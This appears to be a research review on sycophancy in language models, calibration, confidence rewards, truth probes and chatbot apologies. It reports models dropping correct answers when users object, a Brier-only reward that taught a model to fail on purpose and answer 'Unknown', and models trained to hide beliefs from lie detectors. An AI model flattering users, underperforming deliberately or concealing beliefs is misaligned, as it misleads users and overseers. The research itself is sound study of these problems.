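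Preference training can amplify a six-point lean towards agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by 11. A rater who leans slightly towards agreement can produce an assistant that nearly always agrees, if the reward model captures the lean accurately and training runs close to the optimum.

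Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on questions from users who stated a misconception. It scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher nearly half the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Training on these preferences would make a model more likely to give way when a user objects, but these results don't show what the model has stored about the misconception.

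In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

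The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in small-scale tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. OpenAI gave this explanation without measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Still, it fits the calculation above well, because each change looked beneficial on its own and their combined effect on the model's manner was large.

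### Calibration after preference training

If training removes hedges from right and wrong answers alike, confidence should become a poorer guide to accuracy. Researchers usually check this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

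Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall simply because a model gets more answers right. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.25 if it is right 70% of the time. In both cases, its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right.

That may be what happened in the experiments by Leng and colleagues. They say ordinary preference training harms calibration, but for their Llama model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the supervised version, and accuracy rose in most of those cases. Their clearer evidence is that the supervised models used a range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

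Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by three methods on the same data for *Know When You're Wrong*. They measured confidence from the model's probabilities, such as the probability of "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.135 after GRPO and 0.117 after DPO. They argue that supervised fine-tuning promotes calibration because it trains the model to match the frequencies in its data, whereas reward training concentrates probability on whatever scores best.

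But the starting model had an ECE of 0.163, so GRPO and DPO both reduced the error. That model had also already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, but is weaker evidence about what damaged it. Unlike ordinary example replies, the supervised data also included the question "Is this answer correct?" with its right answer, which directly teaches the model about its own errors.

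Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding agreement is enough to damage calibration. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model earned one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost one for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus for words of certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. Despite the paper's title, a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, not its wording. The training may therefore have changed what the model says to users without changing its confidence in facts, or it may have been too weak to change much at all.

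Nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on the largest systems, and the companies rarely publish it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None included a calibration result. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 that showed how preference training affected the model's calibration, but it stopped including such results in later reports.

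### Rewards written for the phrase itself

Developers can also reward a phrase on purpose. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this for refusals in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had found that raters without detailed instructions relied on their own habits. Some, for instance, favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting this would require writing new instructions and collecting the ratings again.

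Their method breaks the desired behaviour into short propositions about a reply, each true or false: it refuses, it contains a brief apology, it judges the user, it includes disallowed content. A language model acting as grader reads the reply and gives the probability that each one is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

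Here $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated replies of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, a judgemental refusal and a reply that complied with a harmful request. They then fitted the weights so that better replies scored higher in total, by a fixed margin where possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b) \in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

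where $y_a$ is the better reply of each pair in the set $D$. There are few weights to fit, so this takes little computation, and a developer who changes the policy can refit them without hiring new raters.

Under the rules, the ideal reply to most harmful requests is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A user who asks about self-harm should get a more empathetic refusal, and a user with a harmless request should get an answer. The model trained with these rules scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe replies with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety ratings. The baseline was also very safe, but it refused too many harmless requests.

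The apology in such a refusal has its own weight in the reward. If that weight were 0.3, a made-up figure, and $\beta$ were 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of including the apology by about 20. Neither the weight nor the proposition refers to regret, or to anything else inside the model. The ideal refusal in OpenAI's draft Model Spec, from the same year, had no apology, so whether an assistant says sorry when it refuses can depend on a line in a policy.

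The decision to refuse is different, because the model can be rewarded both for apologising to one user and for helping another only if it distinguishes between their requests. A rule about wording can therefore strengthen a connection between a phrase and an internal signal about the request.

### Rewards for accurate doubt

Much recent training rewards only correctness, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward contains no term for wording. If the model is right with probability $p$, it earns $p$ on average whatever confidence it states. Yet doubt tends to disappear, most obviously because "I don't know" earns 0 and a guess earns more than 0 on average. (Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining push developers the same way.)

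Rewarding correctness also concentrates a model's probability on fewer replies. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that if the objective doesn't reward variety, a model can do no better than putting all its probability on a single correct reply. A model trained to be that certain on familiar problems may be just as certain when it gets unfamiliar ones wrong. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence, measured from its probabilities, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98.

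The model's stated confidence became almost useless for identifying which answers to doubt, a decline that ECE would have missed. Over five sets of mathematics problems, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, even though accuracy rose from 46% to 57% and ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. It is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. The best known is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

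$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $c$, so the best choice is $c = p$. A model with a 55% chance of being right loses 0.41 on average by stating 95%, and 0.25 by stating 55%. Squaring the distance is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, the model would lose 0.45 on average by stating 100% and 0.495 by stating 55%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

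The term $p(1-p)$ also shrinks to zero when $p$ does, so a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards encourage this strategy and tested them on models with a few billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder questions in a reading test with some sources removed, and on the easier problems in a difficult mathematics set.

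| Reward | If right | If wrong | Reading, hard | Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 19.2% | 33.1% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model learned to fail on purpose. Adding 1 point for correctness fixes the incentive. A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so it always gains by trying harder. Doubling the penalty changes the average to $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below a half, so the model does best by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. In the reading test, accuracy fell by half on hard questions but only from 63%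 to 53% on easy ones. In some runs the model answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. A user might take that for an honest admission of ignorance, although the model would have got some of those questions right.

In Tan and colleagues' tests on this model, correctness plus Brier, which they credit to Damani and colleagues, lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Rewarding correctness alone left the model the most overconfident, while correctness plus Brier left it well calibrated on another mathematics set. The hybrid in the last row is harder to explain. By their theorem it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, yet it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the mathematics problems in the table, so a sound incentive evidently doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

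Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy with their bigger model. Compared with GRPO on correctness alone, adding the Brier penalty cut ECE from 0.372 to 0.139, but accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. Average accuracy across all five test sets fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%, because three of them improved.

They blame a conflict between correctness and calibration. When a model's confident replies are more often right, making right replies more likely also makes the model more confident, but an overconfident model needs to become less confident. They therefore give each part of the reply its own reward. The correctness reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward changes only those of the tokens that state the confidence. This should also stop a model from failing on purpose, since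 the answer's tokens get no reward for calibration. Average accuracy was 60.8% with the split and 57.3% without it, and ECE was 0.128 with it and 0.258 without it.

Scoring rules require a number, so these experiments train models to write statements like "Confidence: 55%". A model that learns to do this might still never write "I think", but that matters less than where the number comes from. Ma and colleagues have the model answer each problem eight times, then train the confidence stated with each answer towards a mixture of the accuracy across all eight and whether that answer was right. The training therefore measures how often the model gets a question right, which labellers have to guess.

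## What it means for a model to know something

Suppose an assistant apologises for correctly saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia. To claim that the apology conflicts with what the model knows, a researcher needs a measure of its knowledge that is independent of the apology. Researchers commonly use four: the model's answer to a direct question in a fresh conversation, the agreement among its repeated answers, the probability it assigns to an answer, and a probe on its activations. These measures can give different results for the same model and fact.

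### Asking once and asking many times

If the model names Canberra as Australia's capital in a fresh conversation, where the user hasn't objected, it probably has the fact stored, though it could have guessed. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because it may answer correctly when the question is worded differently. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model which picks the most probable token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when it gives a correct one a higher overall probability.

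A researcher can also ask the model whether a statement it made was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that this reveals much, since the model can produce a reply that fits its training without drawing on any internal record. In practice, the method works fairly well. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, even though some of the lies came from models fine-tuned to lie.

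Asking a model the same question many times shows how settled its answer is. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Such variation suggests that the model is partly guessing. But answers also vary in wording, so a program has to group them by meaning before counting them.

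Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a way to do this called semantic entropy. They sample several answers, then use a smaller language model to check whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both implications hold, the two answers go in the same group. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

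(Kuhn and colleagues weight each answer by its probability. Counting answers, as here, is a simpler variant that Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.)

In an invented example, a model gives ten sampled answers to each of two questions. Nine answers to the first question mean Canberra and one means Sydney. The second question asks for the year of an obscure treaty, and four answers give 1743, three give 1745 and three give 1748.

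$$\text{SE}_1 = -(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

$$\text{SE}_2 = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

The scores are in nats because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with ten different meanings would score 2.30. If the program had compared exact wording instead, and no two answers used the same words, both questions would have scored 2.30 and looked equally uncertain.

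Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79. Three alternatives, including entropy without grouping answers by meaning and a probe on activations, scored about 0.69 or 0.70. The probe scored even lower when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

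Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes consistently, because it measures how much the answers agree, whether or not they are correct. If nine of the ten answers to the first question had been Sydney and one Canberra, the score would still be 0.33. The program that groups the answers can also make mistakes. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, and so counted the model as uncertain.

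Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to use less compute by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. The probe needs no answer key, but because it learns from the entropy scores, it misses consistent errors just as they do.

### The probability of an answer

The probability that a model will write an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$ is the product of its token probabilities:

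$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer can be computed exactly, but it applies to a specific string of words rather than to the fact they express. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4. Neither probability is very high, but the two answers mean the same thing, and together they have a probability of 0.9. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because each token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

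Another approach is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability of the token for "true". This probability, called P(True), measures whether the model can recognise a correct answer, which may be easier than producing one. Both kinds of probability come from the model's output, so fine-tuning can change them without changing what the model has stored.

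### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

Gekhman and colleagues asked whether a model can have a fact stored and still fail to show it in any of its probabilities. They define knowledge by ranking. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all the pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with the model. Then

$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

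is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external method may use only the probabilities the model outputs, while an internal one may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a margin too large to be chance.

One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Google's Gemma model was to write them put three pairs in the right order, because Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. P(True) ranked five pairs correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly, though Gemma never wrote "Volvo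 Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

The full study used about 1,700 questions, which asked who a person's spouse is, who wrote a book, who makes a product or which record label a musician is on. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on other questions of the same four types, after removing any that overlapped with the test facts.

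The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. This gap is relative, so if the best external method ranked 60% of pairs correctly, a 40% gap would put the probe at 84%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, but the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

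Those figures show that activations can carry information about an answer that the model practically never writes. They are weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because ranking is a weak test. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 47% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. It ranked them correctly, but a user who trusted only scores above 50% would have rejected both.

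The definition requires the internal method to beat every external method, but Gekhman and colleagues could only test three. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 2,000 labelled questions while the external methods had no such training, so part of the gap may come from that. They asked each question in only one wording and didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that links a book to its author also knows that the author was a writer. Sampling took too much compute for them to test larger models.

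### What else a probe might be reading

A probe trained to label statements as true or false may learn to detect something other than truth that also matches the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier truth probe on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, and trained the probe on plain statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. It classified new statements about science with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements to only 53% to 60%.

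More training data would remove some of these errors, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain. To train a probe, people need statements they can label with certainty, and these tend to be uncontroversial and easy to check. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" or "found in textbooks" will do just as well on them as one that detects truth. It may fail only on claims that nobody can label, where a probe would be most useful. A probe might also detect how easily the model recalls the subject, whether or not the model gets the answer right.

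Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels by looking for logical consistency. Their probe gives a statement the probability $p^+$ and its negation $p^-$, and training minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it makes both terms zero, even though its output carries no information about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their versions of the probe often did almost exactly this. In the model's last layer, the probe averaged 0.97 on plain sentences and 0.04 on negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

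Even an accurate probe might not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and wouldn't buy shares based on them. Following the philosopher Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann hold that activations represent truth only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can sometimes be mistaken. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets similar tests of accuracy, coherence, use by the model, and uniformity across subjects, and argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

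### Better probes and their limits

Later work partly explains the trouble with negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. The early layers seem to mix truth with whether the sentence contains "not", and later layers separate the two.

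This can't be the whole explanation for the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model. Their model was older and their statements more varied, and either difference may have mattered. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes worked well for recalled facts but much less well for statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic, and that simply telling the model to judge correctness changed the direction the probe found.

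Another reply to the objections is to train a probe on data unrelated to the behaviour under study. A probe trained on conversations that contain apologies may learn to recognise when a user objects. A probe trained on plain statements about cities cannot learn this, so if it still separates right from wrong answers in the conversations, it is more likely to be detecting something about truth. Researchers can also apply a probe while the model is writing an answer. This measures a momentary belief, which may differ from what the model says in a fresh conversation.

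Failure on unrelated data is harder to interpret. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, such as logical and empirical, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to those five. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so the narrower probes had missed a shared direction. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other kinds in base models than in chat models, which suggests that fine-tuning makes their representations less alike. A truth probe trained on plain facts may therefore be least reliable when an assistant is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

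Another problem is that a two-way probe must call every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about the statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes.

Steering a model along a probe's direction can test Harding's requirement that the model uses what the probe reads, but Sadeghi and Becker's results showed that a failed test proves little. Even a successful test can't show that the direction represents truth, because steering along a direction for "commonly believed" could also change the model's answers.

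The hardest tests use deliberate falsehoods. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the same character gave both the right and wrong answers. The probes may have been detecting the role rather than the falsehood.

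*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to hide a belief, and their written reasoning confirmed that they held it. The probes and the detector based on token probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because the test favoured beliefs that appear in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

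### Several signals in one conversation

Most of these studies compare one measure with the truth. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four confidence signals with one another in the same conversations. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. The user then sent one of several fixed messages, which either supplied an answer or only asked again, agreed or objected.

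The corrections came mostly from supplying the right answer. Asking again corrected none of the 81 errors. Giving the model the right answer corrected 57, and giving it the right answer while also saying it was wrong corrected 65. Objecting without offering another answer corrected 12 errors and turned 71 of the right answers into wrong ones.

For each answer, Tran recorded the model's stated confidence, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, P(True), and the output of a linear probe. Tran trained the probe on the first answers to predict correctness and kept it fixed afterwards. The table shows the average change in each signal from the first answer to the second. Accuracy on the first answers was 59.5%.

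| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points while stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again, stated confidence fell but the token probability and the probe's output rose. A researcher could report that the model had become more confident, less confident or neither, depending on which signal they used.

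The probe's reading rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that the model kept when asked again. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the model switched away from a right one. Tran suggests that the probe tracks whichever answer the model sticks with, rather than the truth. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, this pattern held for the main Qwen model and, more weakly, for a Llama model, but not for four others. The signals disagreed with one another across more of the models, although the exact form of the disagreement varied.

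Tran also repeated the 81 questions in a fresh chat, and the model got all of them wrong again. This isn't strong evidence that it lacked the knowledge, because it always chose its most probable next token and so was bound to give nearly the same answer to the same question. Sampling would have been a better test. When allowed to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong and 62% of those it kept getting right, so it had some ability to distinguish between them.

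As Tran argues, two measures that move in opposite directions can't both be good estimates of a single belief. The model might still have a single belief that some of the measures estimate poorly. Stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right first answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). Token probability may rise because text already in the conversation is easier to repeat, and the probe had never been trained on second answers. P(True) held up best when the user objected with a wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.86, almost the same as before, while those of token probability and the probe fell from 0.85 to about 0.64. This part of the study was exploratory, and the AUROCs come from one model on one set of questions. Tran did no steering, so the results don't show which signal the model uses.

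"The model's belief" is therefore too vague for judging an apology unless we name the measure. P(True) gives the clearest result for a case like Canberra. In the 30 conversations where the model gave up a right answer after the user objected and suggested a wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85 on average. P(True) can't start above 1, so the new answers averaged at most about 0.15, meaning that by this measure the model rated them as probably false.

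## Apologies when a user objects

When people apologise, they usually admit a fault, express regret and commit themselves to doing better. They can also concede a point without regret, as a chess player does when she changes her mind and says "You're right, the bishop was pinned". People also say "I'm sorry" to the bereaved out of politeness, without having done anything wrong. The assistant that apologises for naming Canberra as Australia's capital combines the language of apology, concession and politeness in one reply, so researchers have to check separately whether it changed its answer, whether the first answer was wrong, and whether it behaves differently afterwards.

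### Can a chatbot apologise?

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like the recording a bank plays to callers on hold. They contrast these with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve typical features. Among other things, the speaker gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, names the principle behind the wrong, feels sorrow or guilt, and keeps a promise not to do it again. The bank's recording has perhaps two of the twelve features, since it acknowledges the delay and reaches the person who suffered it.

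Chatbot apologies can be empty. In one example, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that a wrong answer the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to help make things right, even though the conversation contained no earlier answer.

Smith's list describes an ideal apology, so chatbots' failure to meet it shows only that they don't make the best apologies. Magnus and colleagues support their stronger claim, that chatbots can't sincerely apologise at all, with one argument about language and one about morality.

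The argument about language starts from J. L. Austin's idea of a performative, an utterance that does something instead of describing something, as when an umpire calls a player out. Apologising is a performative, and it requires a speaker with beliefs, intentions and the right standing. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. They cite Williams and Bayne, who give the best reply by arguing that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs.

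Magnus and colleagues answer that an apology also needs first-person beliefs, and that a model can learn to write "I was wrong" from other people's sentences without having any. Whether a model has such beliefs is partly an empirical question. Anthropic found that models can often classify their own statements as truthful or not, which suggests that a model may represent something about its own earlier answer, though this falls far short of accepting blame.

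The moral argument is that accepting an apology means treating the speaker as accountable and able to make credible commitments. Many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, and they tend to apologise whenever a user complains, with or without good reason. These limits belong to particular products, since some assistants already remember earlier conversations and a developer could train one to apologise only for real mistakes. Magnus and colleagues accept that chatbots may improve in these ways, but deny that better behaviour after an apology would show a change of heart. One could also treat the apology as the company's, as with the bank's recording. A company can take responsibility and change its model, but the apology is meaningful only if the company actually does so.

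Some philosophers suggest that it is useful to pretend that a chatbot makes assertions, because users can learn about the world from its output. Magnus and colleagues see no such benefit in pretending that it apologises, unless it apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none. Users could then learn something from its apologies. This is close to the connection view of trained phrases, which researchers can test without settling whether a machine can feel regret.

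### Apologising and keeping the answer

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of how models respond to objections, reported in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They wrote 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law and history, split equally between requests for facts, explanations and advice. Each of 14 models answered every question once and then received an objection written from a template.

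The user could object in six ways: deny the fact ("That's completely false"), attack the evidence, attack the model's competence, appeal to established knowledge, question the model's right to give advice, or warn that the advice could do harm. Each type of objection had a mild, medium and strong version. Three types suited questions of fact, three explanations and five advice, which gives 70 × (3 + 3 + 5) × 3 = 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. The templates did not depend on what the model had said, so no objection contained a specific correction.

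A language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, then labelled every reply on four layers:

| Layer | Question | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What happened to the original claim? | Kept 65.0%, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Authority | Who has the final word? | The model 75.0%, the user or an outside expert 25.0% |
| Social | How does the reply treat the user? | Validates 85.1%, pushes back 2.3%, neutral 12.6% |
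| Support | What backs up the reply? | Reasoning 55.9%, a named source 12.0%, neither 32.1% |

The judge also recorded whether each reply contained an explicit apology. About 33% did, and 59% of those kept the original claim unchanged, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. The claim changed in some way in 35% of all replies and 41% of those with an apology, so an apology is only weak evidence that the model changed its claim.

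In one of the study's examples, a user doubts that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model replies, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." Two other language models rated about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions as correct, so in most of these conversations the model had no error to apologise for. The model was right to keep its claim, but a user who skims the reply may think it has corrected itself.

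Apologies also became more common as objections got stronger, appearing in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. "That's completely false" contains no more evidence than "I don't think that's quite right", so apologies seem to depend on the user's tone. This fits the overlay view but doesn't fully test it, because too few factual answers were wrong to compare apologies for right and wrong ones.

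The models differed widely, and the differences did not follow size or capability. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. When Grok 4.1 and the larger Qwen model apologised, they kept their claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small models, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, more often changed theirs when they apologised. However, Haiku and the two small models kept only about 34% to 41% of their claims overall, compared with 90% or more for Grok and Qwen. Most of the difference would therefore appear even if apologising were unrelated to keeping a claim, so it is weak evidence that an apology from Haiku is a better sign that it has changed its claim.

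The models' responses also depended on the kind of objection. When the user denied a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than its average, and the DeepSeek model 25 points less often. GPT-5.2 rarely dropped a claim, but when users warned of harm, it kept its claims unchanged 24.5 points less often than usual. In 57% of the health cases and 49% of the legal ones, the reply deferred to someone else, often by telling the user to see a doctor or a lawyer.

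The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. An expert labelled 320 of the replies by hand, and the judge agreed with the expert 97% of the time about apologies but only 71% of the time about what happened to the claim. Cohen's kappa for the judgments about claims was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human experts was only slightly higher, at 0.54. The main difficulty was telling a kept claim from a softened one. Merging kept with softened claims, and dropped with replaced ones, raised kappa to 0.67. The exact figure of 59% is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that most apologies accompany a surviving claim is safer, since counting softened claims as surviving can only increase the share.

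### Giving up a right answer

Earlier research focused on the opposite failure, in which the model apologises and drops a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues found that their preference data favoured agreement, and that assistants often backed down when asked "Are you sure?" Alnasser and colleagues report that in the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, models reversed about 46% of their answers after such a challenge, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

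Those were older models, and GPT-5.2's 0.8% suggests that some recent ones are much less likely to change their answers. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer study also covers explanations and advice, where a model can soften its reply without reversing it. The objections in that study also never offered another answer for the model to switch to, as a user who insists on Sydney does, which probably helps explain why so few replies replaced one claim with another.

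Counting only abandoned right answers also leaves out the wrong answers that a model corrects when challenged. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both in four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a free reply up to a fixed limit. Finally, the program added "Final answer: (" and recorded the most probable letter.

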